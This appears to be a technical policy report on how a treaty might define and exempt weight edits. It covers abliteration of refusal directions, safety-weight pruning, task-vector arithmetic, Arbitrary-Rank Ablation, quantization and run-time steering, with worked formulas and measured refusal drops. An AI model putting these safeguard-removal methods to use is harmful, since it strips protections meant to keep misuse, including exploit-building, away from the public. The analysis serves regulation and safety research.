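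Deleting the weights that scored highest for refusals removed the refusals, but it also cut average accuracy on six standard tests from 0.58 to about 0.35, close to random guessing. Wei and colleagues therefore selected weights that scored high for refusals but not for ordinary replies. If refusals depend mostly on weights A and B, and ordinary replies on B and C, only A qualifies. Setting the selected weights to zero, fewer than 3% of the total, raised the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse from 0 to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 0.5.

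Removing ranks gave a similar result. A matrix can be written as a sum of simple matrices, each the product of one column and one row of numbers, and its rank is the smallest number of these simple matrices needed. The term r rᵀ W in the projection edit is one of them. In the smaller Llama 2 model, removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, about 2.5%, was enough to break the safeguards. In one case accuracy did not fall, although the model failed to refuse 71% of harmful requests in normal use and over 90% under attack.

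The measurements are fairly crude. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of typical refusal phrases, so incoherent text would also count. An average accuracy just above 0.5 allows for a noticeable loss of ability. They tested only Llama 2 chat models, and *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cautions that safety may depend on more of the weights in newer models. But *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) cites several later studies that put the share of parameters involved below 1%.

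The small set of weights that this search identifies depends heavily on the examples used. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with ten different collections of harmful requests. They divided the number of weights that appeared in all ten selections by the number that appeared in at least one, so identical selections would score 1. The two scoring methods from the 2024 paper gave overlaps between 0.28 and 0.72 in four models. When they removed weights that also matter for ordinary replies, the overlap fell to between 0.15 and 0.37. This measure is strict because it counts only weights shared by all ten selections, and pairs of selections would overlap more.

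*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion for models that also process images. In a heavily pruned model, the rate of genuine refusals was 32.5% after removing 30 components that had seemed critical to safety, and 32.6% after removing random components. So a treaty could not protect safeguards by listing weights that nobody may change.

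Freezing the weights would not work either. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on 100 harmless examples, and it then failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests. When they repeated this with about two thirds of the weights frozen, starting with those most important for safety, it still failed to refuse 89%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safeguard.

Pruning can also strengthen safeguards. Wei and colleagues found that deleting the weights least relevant to refusals made the model slightly more resistant to attack. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes a way to remove weights associated with unsafe output, and reports that repeated small cuts preserve usefulness much better than a single cut of 3%. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), pruning that reduced harmful output also made aligned models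 refuse more often. A rule against deleting safety-related weights would therefore hinder some work on making models safer, unless it distinguished between deletions by their effects.

### Safeguards lost by accident

Engineers who prune, quantize or merge models usually just want a smaller, faster or more versatile model. They tend to test its knowledge and reasoning, which may not reveal that it now refuses fewer harmful requests.

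The effect of pruning depends on how much of the model it removes. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) measured the effect of ordinary pruning on Qwen 2.5 7B. Attempts to get around the unpruned model's safeguards succeeded 7.7% of the time. Deleting 20% of the weights left the rate between 8.0% and 9.3%, depending on the method. Deleting half of them with a more careful method raised it to 17.3%, or to 25.0% when the deletions had to follow a regular pattern that suits the hardware. Deleting half with the crudest method lowered the rate to 5.7%, but that model could no longer solve any of the school mathematics problems it was tested on, so its low rate is not evidence of safety.

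Removing whole layers does more harm. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) found that removing layers from small models in several families cut their refusal rates on unsafe prompts from 66–97% to 29–51%. Developers often repair a pruned model with brief retraining, and the data they use affects what it refuses afterward. Like the original, a version of Qwen repaired with data that included safety examples refused nearly all unsafe prompts and about half of the harmless ones. A version repaired without safety examples refused only 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones, so it would look better on a test that measured only unnecessary refusals.

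Research on quantization has produced mixed results. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 51 combinations of model and number format, covering six models with up to 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, text quality stayed within two percentage points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were among the study's 11 models quantized with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods that store each weight in 4 bits. The largest loss was in Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the Llama models tested. A different family of formats produced the other two cases, both at fewer than 4 bits, and none at 4 bits or more.

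Kadadekar also compared the refusal direction before and after quantization. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.97 in every quantized model examined, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Unlike with the projection edit, a model can lose most of its refusals while its refusal direction stays almost intact, so an inspector who checked only the direction would miss the loss.

Other sources find smaller or less consistent effects. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reviews earlier work in which quantization sometimes weakened refusals and sometimes strengthened them, and moderate 4-bit rounding could even improve a model's trustworthiness. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) summarizes studies in which quantized models lost their safeguards without any clear drop in fluency, or recovered up to 83% of sensitive information that developers had trained them to forget.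 The results seem to depend so much on the model and the format that only a direct test of refusals can show whether a particular quantized model has kept its safeguards.

Some quantization methods involve learning. *Q-realign* (2026) uses training to adjust the rounding settings, and restores the safeguards of a fine-tuned model with 7 billion weights in 40 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. An exemption for non-learning methods would cover this one too if it listed "quantization" without specifying what kind.

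Whether a merged model keeps its safeguards depends on the models that go into it. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged pairs of specialist models descended from the same safety-trained Llama 2 chat model. None of the merged models, at either of two sizes, complied with plainly harmful requests. Merging with a model that lacks safeguards is riskier. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud et al., 2024) reported that several popular merging methods pass on misalignment along with expertise. Checking each model before a merge is not enough either. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that someone can deliberately prepare models that each behave safely but produce an unsafe model when merged.

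A model can become less likely to refuse even when nobody changes its weights. Many recent open models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks. Operators can speed up such a model by using fewer experts for each token. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models, using about two thirds of the usual experts and prompts that told the model not to refuse. Harmful answers rose significantly in three models, by 6.6, 9.5 and 18.4 percentage points, while scores on the MMLU exam questions fell by less than two points. At least two of the other models became safer. Most of the harm to safety arose while the model processed the prompt and produced its first few tokens, and using all the usual experts for that part largely repaired it. A treaty that regulates safety-relevant edits would not cover this loss,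 because such edits are by definition changes to weights.

These accidental losses are a hard case for drafters, because a rule based on results would cover some firms that only wanted to save memory.

### Learning imported through arithmetic

Adding or subtracting a task vector involves no learning at the time of the edit. No error score guides the change, apart from any tests used to choose λ. The edit also takes very little computation. For a model the size of gpt-oss-120b, computing the difference between two sets of weights, scaling it and applying it takes three arithmetic operations per weight, or about 350 billion in total. A model of that size that used all its weights on every token would need more operations than that to process two tokens. Laws and draft treaties measure training in these operations, called FLOP.

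But the vector comes from training. Ilharco and colleagues present this as an advantage, since people can reuse what publicly available models have learned without needing the data or any further training. They searched Hugging Face for models compatible with a text classifier of their own and found 427. They tried adding each model's task vector and kept the best one for each of four tasks, which raised the average score only slightly, from 78.1 to 78.6. Gains were larger with image classifiers. Adding the vectors of two specialist classifiers to a general model produced a single model that reached 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average. Adding the vectors of all eight specialists produced one that reached 91.2%.

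A vector that removes refusals can be reused in the same way. Suppose one laboratory fine-tunes a chat model to comply with harmful requests and publishes the difference, (0, 0.4) in the two-weight example. Someone else has a mathematics version of the chat model, with weights (1.7, 1.5). With two additions, that person can apply the published vector and get (1.7, 1.9), a model that keeps the mathematical skill but no longer refuses. A treaty that covered only the computation on that person's computer would exempt the edit, although it transfers the result of a training run that used harmful answers. Bhardwaj and colleagues computed a safety vector once for each type of fine-tuning and applied it unchanged to models trained for five different purposes, which suggests that such transfers can succeed. However, they tested only the addition of safety, in descendants of a single model.

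Subtracting a task vector is the same as adding it with its sign reversed. For example, subtracting (0, −0.4) and adding (0, 0.4) produce the same weights. It would therefore not work for a treaty to regulate addition but exempt subtraction on the grounds that subtraction removes behaviour rather than introducing it.

A more promising approach is to look at where an edit's inputs came from. The projection edit uses a direction computed from the model's own activations, so the only training behind it is the training that produced the model. Subtracting part of the difference between a chat model and its base model also relies only on training the developer had already done. A vector from someone else's fine-tuning run, however, brings in training from outside the model's history. A treaty could therefore exempt an arithmetic edit only if all the training behind its inputs was already part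 of that history.

Merging two independently fine-tuned models would fail that condition, even though merging is one of the things a non-learning exemption is supposed to allow. Drafters could count the computing used to train the models being merged toward the merged model's total, so that only large combinations would need permission. This would limit the import of capabilities from large training runs, but it would do little to protect safeguards, because the vector that Bhardwaj and colleagues used came from fine-tuning a model on 100 questions and answers, which takes far too little computing to reach any threshold.

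## When an edit without training is still optimization

An edit that uses only the model's own weights and activations can still involve a search for the best result. Researchers describe edits that remove refusals as "training-free", "gradient-free" or "fine-tuning-free". These labels refer to different properties, and an edit can have one without the others, but a drafter might take them to mean the same thing.

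### Four properties

For the purposes of an exemption, the properties can have the following definitions:

- No gradient: no step calculates how to change numbers in order to reduce an error score.
- No training data: the procedure uses no examples. A weaker version allows example requests but no example answers.
- Closed form: a formula gives the final weights directly, with no repeated improvement.
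- No optimization: no step compares possible results by a score to find a better one.

Optimization is the broadest of these ideas. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes training a network as finding the best parameters, for example by minimizing an objective function, and gradient descent is only one of several techniques it covers.

A model can be trained without gradients. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of large language models by making many copies of a model, changing each copy slightly at random, scoring the copies and moving the original weights towards the changes that scored well. In the earlier example of a model with one weight, w starts at 3 and the correct output for an input of 2 is 10. A copy with w = 2 has an error of 36 and a copy with w = 4 has an error of 4, so the method increases w.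 *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that this takes only forward passes, which are also all that ordinary use of a model involves. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) also examines pre-training and finds that it needs many altered copies per update. The same paper calls a related method a "gradient estimator", so lawyers could disagree about whether an estimated gradient counts as a gradient.

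Conversely, a procedure can compute gradients without training anything, like the pruning method described earlier that uses them only to score weights for deletion.

Closed form and optimization are harder to separate. Dividing 10 by 2 gives w = 5 in one step, but 5 is also the weight that minimizes the error. Similarly, of all the matrices whose output has no component along the refusal direction r, the projection formula gives the one closest to the original. In the earlier example, it changes the output (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6), a distance of 2. The output (2, −1.5) also has no component along r, but it is 2.5 away. Even rounding a weight to the nearest available number minimizes the size of the change. If "optimization" covered every calculation whose result is the best by some measure, hardly any edit would be exempt, so the definition above refers to the steps someone takes and not to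 the result.

### The plain projection

In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) applied the projection edit to an open-weight model with about 320 billion weights. They computed candidate directions at nine layers, tried removing each one, and kept the direction with the best score, although they write that the method needs "no gradient-based training and no optimization". The score rose when the edited model answered harmful requests and fell when its behaviour on harmless ones changed. A similar selection step took Arditi and colleagues about an hour for their largest models.

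Under the definition above, choosing the best candidate is optimization. It is a weak kind because the list is fixed in advance and no result influences which candidate is tried next. Someone who uses a direction that another person has already selected skips the comparison and only applies the formula. Whether that edit counts as optimization depends on whether a rule covers the whole procedure or only its last step.

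The example requests count as data, but they come without answers, so the projection meets only the weaker version of "no training data".

### Automated search

The projection formula doesn't specify some choices, such as how much of the direction to remove and in which parts of the model. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, people usually set these by hand in early versions of the method, whereas newer software searches for good values. In each trial, the software edits the model, counts its remaining refusals and measures how far its behaviour on harmless requests has drifted from the original model's. It uses the results of earlier trials to choose the values for later ones.

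A common measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the original probability p of each possible next token with the edited model's probability q:

drift = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Suppose the original model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.88 and "Lyon" 0.12, and the edited model gives them 0.80 and 0.20. The drift is 0.88 × ln(1.1) + 0.12 × ln(0.6), or about 0.023. If the edit had not changed either probability, the drift would be zero.

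Edits that remove more refusals usually cause more drift. A weak edit might leave 40 refusals out of 100 with a drift of 0.02, and a strong one might leave 5 with a drift of 0.30. The search might then find a medium-strength edit that leaves 8 refusals with a drift of 0.06. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* set a limit on drift and chose the edit with the fewest refusals from those below the limit.

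*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study of introspection in language models, used a similar search with hundreds of trials, in which another language model scored the replies for harm and coherence. The search used Bayesian optimization, which computes no gradient of the model. Each trial applies a closed-form formula, but the whole search repeatedly improves its result. A developer could therefore accurately call the edit "gradient-free" but not "optimization-free".

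Optimization can also determine the direction itself. The difference in means gives every harmful request equal weight. In the earlier example, the two harmful requests differ from the harmless average by (2, 4) and (4, 4), which average to (3, 4). *WRDO* (2026) instead keeps a separate direction for each request and searches for better proportions in which to combine them. Proportions of 75% and 25%, for instance, would give (2.5, 4).

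### Directions learned by gradient descent

Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal directions using a gradient search that has most of the features of ordinary training. It uses an explicit error score and data that pairs requests with desired replies, including compliant replies to some harmful requests. But it freezes the model's weights and adjusts only the direction, which would have 2,880 numbers in a model the size of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 116.8 billion weights.

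Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to find these directions, then removed them from the model's activations. The projection formula can also remove them from the weights, in a single closed-form step that uses no gradient. A rule that defined training as gradient updates to a model's weights would not cover this procedure.

### Arbitrary-Rank Ablation

Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), a 2026 method, edits weights without using a refusal direction. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* describes it as "optimisation-based" and also lists it among fine-tuning-free techniques. ARA records the inputs and outputs of selected weight matrices while the model processes harmless and harmful requests. It then fits an update to each matrix that aims to keep the outputs for harmless requests the same, move the outputs for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones, and move them away from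 their original values. An automated search sets the balance between these aims.

ARA fits the update with a quasi-Newton method, which compares successive gradients to estimate how quickly the slope is changing and uses this to choose the size of the next step. In the one-weight example, the slope of the error was −16 at w = 3 and −3.2 at w = 4.6. It rose by 12.8 over a distance of 1.6, or 8 per unit, so it should reach zero after another 3.2 / 8 = 0.4. That puts w at 5, whereas the second step of plain gradient descent reached 4.92.

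ARA differs from fine-tuning in where it measures the error. Fine-tuning measures it at the model's final output and calculates gradients back through all the layers, which engineers call end-to-end training. ARA measures the error at each matrix's own output and solves for each matrix separately. It still uses data, gradients, an objective and repeated improvement, but it doesn't train the model as a whole. The label "fine-tuning-free" is accurate, but it is little help in deciding whether ARA involves learning.

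### Edited weights, add-on matrices and run-time changes

The same change in behaviour can take several forms. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, describe them with one formula for a single step of a model's arithmetic:

output = (W + ΔW) × input + (b + Δb)

W is the original matrix, b is a list of constants that the model adds, and ΔW and Δb are the changes to them. A developer can store W + ΔW as a new weight file, or ship ΔW separately as a small add-on that the software combines with the original weights. The software can instead change the activations during each forward pass and leave the weight file untouched. Adding a fixed vector to the activations is equivalent to changing b.

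Add-ons are small because ΔW usually has low rank, so it can be stored as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The projection edit has rank one. In the earlier example, r is (0.6, 0.8) and W has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). B is the column (−0.6, −0.8), A is the row (2.0, 0.8), and their product has the rows (−1.2, −0.48) and (−1.6, −0.64). Adding it to W gives the rows (0.8, −0.48) and (−0.6, 0.36), the same edited matrix as before. For a matrix with 2,880 rows and columns, a rank-one add-on would have 5,760 numbers, compared with about 8.3 million in the full matrix. The software in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* holds every edit as an add-on during the search and merges it into the weights only at the end.

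Arditi and colleagues proved that editing the weights is equivalent to removing the direction r from activations at run time. Suppose the residual stream is (4, −3), which has no part along r, and a model component adds (2, 1). The sum is (6, −2), and removing its part along r, (1.2, 1.6), leaves (4.8, −3.6). With edited weights, the component adds (0.8, −0.6) instead, which gives the same result. The proof requires that the stream has no part along r before the component adds to it, so the edit has to cover everything that writes to the stream, including the matrix that supplies the starting vectors.

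Yamaguchi and colleagues say the two forms have mathematically identical effects but associate them with different threat models. A run-time change requires control of the software that runs the model.

*Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) proves that vector and matrix updates to a standard transformer's weights can replicate a prompt's effect.

### Where the equivalence fails

A run-time change is equivalent to a weight edit only if it happens in the right places. Shi and colleagues tested both on the same 253 harmful requests. The model refused 17.4% of them after they edited all the weights that write to the residual stream, and 26.5% when they instead removed the direction only between layers. A likely reason is that the MLP within a layer can read the direction before it is removed at the end of that layer.

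Rounding can also undo part of a stored edit. The model in that study stores most of its weights in 8 bits, so the edited values had to be rounded again, which restored some of the component along r. The refusal rate was 3.1% when the researchers removed the direction at run time, but between 9.4% and 18.8% with the stored edit, depending on how they applied it.

Some models, including Gemma 2, rescale each component's output before adding it to the residual stream. If the rescaling doubles the second number, the edited output (0.8, −0.6) becomes (0.8, −1.2), which has a component of −0.48 along r. A plain weight edit then doesn't fully remove r, though removing it directly from the residual stream does.

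More general run-time changes and weight changes can each do things the other cannot. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, show that small changes of both kinds have closely related effects, but that larger differences arise because a layer adds its result to its input. Suppose a layer outputs x + F(x), where F(x) equals x for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. For x = 2, the output is 4. Doubling F by editing its weights raises the output to 6, and so does multiplying the whole output by 1.5 at run time. But for x = −2, the weight edit leaves the output at −2, while the run-time change makes it −3.

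Adila and colleagues also trained run-time changes on several tasks. On average, the changes brought accuracy within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, although the number of values trained was only 0.04% of the number of weights in the model. So an exemption for anything that leaves the weight file unchanged would exempt some learning.

### How the cases fit possible exemptions

In the table, "yes" means the case has the property in the column heading. The last column assumes the developer merges the edit into the weight file, except in the run-time case.

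| Case | No gradient | No training data | Closed form | No optimization | Changes the stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain projection, no comparison of candidates | Yes | No (requests only) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plain projection, direction selected by score | Yes | No (requests only) | Final step only | No | Yes |
| Automated search | Yes | No (requests only) | No | No | Yes |
| Direction learned by gradient descent, then projected out | No | No (requests and replies) | Final step only | No | Yes |
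| Arbitrary-Rank Ablation | No | No (requests only) | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning by evolution strategies | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Plain removal at run time, no comparison of candidates | Yes | No (requests only) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subtracting a ready-made task vector by a fixed amount | Yes | Yes, at the time of the edit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rounding each weight to the nearest value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

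An exemption for edits made "without gradients" would cover the automated search and both versions of the plain projection. It would also cover fine-tuning by evolution strategies, which is training in any ordinary sense. It would not cover ARA or a direction learned by gradient descent. If the exemption ruled out only gradients applied to the model's weights, it would cover the learned direction but still not ARA.

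"Without end-to-end training" would describe ARA, the plain projection and the search. It would describe a learned direction only if "training" excluded calculating gradients through a frozen model. "Closed-form" and "without optimization" are narrower, and would clearly describe the plain projection only if no one had compared candidates. However, a developer could claim that any projection was closed-form by pointing to its final step.

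Read strictly, the phrase "without training data" would cover only rounding and the task vector, and the task vector only because someone else had done the training. If the phrase ruled out only example answers, it would also cover the projection, the search and ARA. An exemption for changes that leave the stored weights unchanged would cover run-time removal and, read literally, any of the other edits if shipped as a separate add-on.

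If an edit needed all four properties to be exempt, no edit in the table that uses example requests would qualify, but subtracting a ready-made task vector still would. Some ordinary compression would also fail to qualify, because several pruning methods run example text through the model to decide which weights to delete. The plain projection uses data in much the same way, so these properties cannot distinguish it from such pruning.

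## How much the edits change and what resists them

If a treaty defined regulated edits by their results, inspectors would have to measure those results. Researchers have tested how often edited models still refuse, whether they lose other abilities, and how well they perform the harmful tasks they no longer refuse. The edits usually remove most refusals with little loss of general knowledge, but the figures vary widely between models, methods and ways of counting. Some researchers have also trained models to keep refusing after an edit, with partial success.

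### How far refusals fall

Arditi and colleagues edited models with up to 72 billion weights. Shi and colleagues applied the same projection to Z.AI's GLM-5.3-Flash, which has about 320 billion. They gave the original and the edited model the same requests from seven public collections, and a language model from a different developer judged which replies were refusals.

| Collection | Requests | Original refused | Edited refused | Fall in points |
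|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaliciousInstruct | 100 | 97% | 8% | 89 |
| AdvBench | 99 | 97% | 13% | 84 |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 94% | 15% | 79 |
| HarmBench | 150 | 92% | 17% | 75 |
| StrongREJECT | 150 | 99% | 38% | 61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 50 | 100% | 48% | 52 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 150 | 51% | 10% | 41 |

The refusal rate fell least on ForbiddenQuestions, by 41 points, but the original model refused only about half of those questions, many of which are sensitive rather than harmful. The edit removed four fifths of those refusals, compared with only about half on SimpleSafetyTests, so the smallest fall does not indicate the most resistance.

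Shi and colleagues computed the refusal direction from AdvBench requests, including the ones in this test. On AdvBench requests they had not used, refusals still fell from 99% to 15%, so the effect extends beyond the examples behind the edit. The choice of direction also matters. In a run-time test on StrongREJECT, removing the refusal direction lowered refusals to 32%, while removing a random direction at right angles to it left them at 99%.

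Most of the remaining refusals concerned a few topics. On StrongREJECT, the edited model still refused 62% of requests about violence, 50% about sexual content and 48% about hate and harassment, but only 21% about non-violent crimes and 15% about illegal goods. On HarmBench, it refused none of 31 requests about cybercrime and 3 of 19 about chemical and biological subjects. These samples are small, but they suggest that the resistant topics are not the ones most discussed as catastrophic risks.

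Shi and colleagues also computed directions from requests about violence, sexual content and hate alone, and removed between one and twelve of them at a time. Refusals on these topics fell from 99% to between 20% and 47%. Some of the lower figures are partly an artefact, because up to a fifth of the replies reached the length limit before reaching an answer. It is unclear why the remaining refusals persisted. The team tested only one model and works for a company that had already published the edited version, so independent replication would be useful.

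### Whether newer models resist better

Developers have known about abliteration since 2024, so newer models might resist it better. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* tested this on five pairs of models with between 4 and 32 billion weights. In each pair, one model came out 9 to 23 months after the other. The study edited every model with three or four direction-based methods and with Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), which uses no refusal direction, under the same search budget and limit on drift. An automatic judge then counted how many of 972 held-out harmful requests each model refused.

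On average, the ten original models refused 80% of the requests and the 42 edited versions refused 32%. The edited versions' refusal rates ranged from under 1% to 90%, and the edit that left the rate at 90% failed completely. The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points.

| Pair | Unedited | After direction-based edits (average) | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
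| Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

After direction-based edits, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than their predecessors'. The OLMo pair gives the clearest sign of growing resistance, because its two models refused about equally often before editing. After one direction-based method, the older OLMo model refused 4% of requests and the newer one 65%. In the two Qwen pairs, the newer model refused more before any edit, which explains roughly all of the increase after direction-based edits.

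Chance also has a large effect. Repeating all ten edits of the two smallest models with different random choices in the search changed the refusal rate by a median of 9 points and by as much as 25. Of the changes in the last two columns of the table, only the OLMo increase after direction-based edits was clearly larger than this noise on both of the study's estimates.

For every newer model, at least one edit reduced refusals to 18% or less. Some abliterated versions published by others refused even less. A public version of the newer OLMo model refused 0.7% of the requests, compared with 10.8% for the study's best edit of that model. Its average score on five ability tests stayed within a point of the original's. The study's figures therefore measure the refusals that remain after a limited search for edits, and a more determined attacker could probably remove more.

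### Costs to other abilities

Shi and colleagues detected no loss of ability in GLM-5.3-Flash. Its scores on four tests of knowledge and mathematics changed by at most one point. However, the tests used samples of only 150 to 500 questions, and the margin of error on MMLU allowed for a drop of up to 3.7 points.

Young found larger losses in some smaller models. Young's 2025 comparison of abliteration tools includes scores on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K for three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, before and after editing with three tools. One tool searches automatically for good settings, and the other two edit the model in a single pass.

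| Model | Original | Automated search | Single-pass tool A | Single-pass tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6% | 40.1% | 43.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 48.3% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.9% | 52.1% | 72.4% | 70.5% |

Most of these differences are small compared with the margin of error, which is about ±2.5 points for each score. But the automated search lowered Yi 1.5's score by almost 19 points and DeepSeek's by about 4.5. No edit lowered an MMLU score by more than 1.6 points, so the edits harmed general knowledge less than multi-step calculation.

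Young suggests that the parts of a model that produce refusals may overlap with those it uses for mathematics. But the single-pass tools left Yi's mathematical ability intact, so the loss may instead come from how the search tool edited it. The single-pass tools may also have preserved more ability because they removed fewer refusals. Young gives refusal rates only for the search tool, and each result comes from a single run, so the data cannot show which explanation is right.

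*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reports that the average scores of its 42 edited models on five tests changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. An additional experiment on Gemma 4 31B, which corrected one of the edits for the rescaling that can let part of a removed direction back into the residual stream, did far more damage. Refusals fell by another 20 points, but the average ability score ended up 21 points below the original model's, and the score on one set of programming problems 53 points below. The corrected edit still met the study's limit on drift, which covers only the first token of each reply, so a small measured drift doesn't guarantee that an edit has spared a model's abilities.

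Edits also change how models respond to harmless requests. The original GLM-5.3-Flash refused 6 of 250 requests that sounded sensitive but were safe, and the edited model refused none. In the study of five pairs, 41 of the 42 edited models refused significantly fewer harmless requests than the originals. Other side effects are harder to anticipate. The same study cites research in which edited models made more optimistic decisions on a task that had triggered no refusals.

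### Willingness and ability

Removing refusals does not give a model new knowledge, because the projection edit only subtracts a component from the existing weights. If the training data never covered a subject, or the model is too weak to solve a problem, the edited model will attempt an answer but probably get it wrong.

An edited model can still score higher on a test, because a refused task usually scores zero. Suppose a model could solve 60 of 100 tasks but refuses 20 of those 60, so it scores 40. Removing the refusals could raise its score to 60, but it still couldn't solve the other 40 tasks.

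*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a comparison from *Ablating Safety* (David and Gervais, 2026) in which removing a single refusal direction at run time raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but raised a score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. David and Gervais tested three Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights, on 30 legitimate security tasks (such as repairing vulnerable code), 20 general tasks and 10 requests for misuse.

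The comparison shows that willingness can rise much more than competence, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the four numbers. The unedited models refused only 17% of the security tasks and the edited models refused 11%, so even full marks on every newly attempted task would have added only about 0.06 to the score. Removing a random direction gave a security score of 0.47, so the rise to 0.50 may be noise. In a separate pilot with fewer prompts, the scores of the same three models fell after the edit, for example from 0.60 to 0.50.

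Unsafe compliance rose more, but this result also comes from few examples. Three models each received ten misuse requests, and unsafe replies rose from 3 in 30 to 14 in 30 (0.47). An automatic rule counted a reply as unsafe if it did not refuse and contained procedural language, which does not establish that the procedure would work. Removing four directions instead of one gave a security score of 0.51 but left unsafe compliance at 0.10, so the 0.47 rate does not apply to every edit of this kind.

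David and Gervais also fine-tuned the models on 240 examples of security tasks. This raised the average security score to 0.87, while unsafe compliance was only 0.13. Some of the gain may reflect practice with the expected form of the answers, since replies were scored against a rubric. Still, fine-tuning improved performance far more than removing refusals did, which supports the idea that the two changes add different things to a model.

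*Willing but Unable* (2026) tested the same distinction with models that write code. It removed the models' refusals, asked them to insert a common type of security flaw into real Python files, and checked for the flaw with three detection programs. According to the summary in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, the edited models complied, but their size limited how often they succeeded.

Results vary more when models work as agents that use tools over many steps. *Abliterated, but Better?* (2026) describes a later study by David and Gervais with 1,500 recorded runs on security tasks. Some families of edited models performed much better than the originals and others performed worse, and in some cases the originals had not refused in the first place. An edit can therefore change performance for reasons other than the loss of refusals.

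Despite these findings, the edits could still be harmful, because some open-weight models already have dangerous abilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that Z.AI's latest model, GLM-5.3, can build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help. Anthropic had limited the release of its own first model with this ability, Claude Mythos Preview, because of the risk of misuse.

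One test asked the models to build a complete exploit for a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to figures relayed in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). On a second test using open-source projects, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored zero.

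Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but other evidence also indicates that open models have become capable in this area. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on its cyber tests. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind. Fasano and colleagues also cite a US government assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber capability.

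An edit that removed GLM-5.3's refusals would make its existing skill at building exploits available to people who could not otherwise get past the refusals. There may be few such people, because in simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same edit would add more risk to an equally capable model whose refusals were hard to bypass by other means.

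### What refusal counts miss

The simplest way to count refusals is to search replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", but this can overcount or undercount them. Young compared phrase search with a trained classifier on 900 replies. Phrase search counted 72.2% as non-refusals and the classifier counted 95.7%, mainly because many edited models answered the question but added a disclaimer. Shi and colleagues found that phrase search can also miss refusals. When a request concerned self-harm, for example, the model might refuse by expressing worry and urging the person to seek help, without using any standard phrase. On SimpleSafetyTests, the edited model's refusal rate was 34% by phrase search and 48% by the judge.

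These errors can cancel out in an average and still distort the result for a single model. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, phrase counts from the start of each reply differed from the judge's by only half a point on average across the 42 edited models, but by 7 points for a typical model. In the main study, agreement between the two methods over full replies fell from 0.73 on the original models to 0.40 on the edited ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two language-model judges agreed much more closely with each other, at 0.82, but nobody checked their verdicts on edited models against human ones.

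*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared automated labels with human ones. Two people labelled 200 replies that original and edited models gave to only ten prompts. A strong commercial model's labels had a correlation of about 0.98 with the human labels, while phrase matching reached about 0.75 and some smaller models did worse. Models were also poor at recognizing refusals in their own output, so an edited model's description of its own behaviour is not a reliable test.

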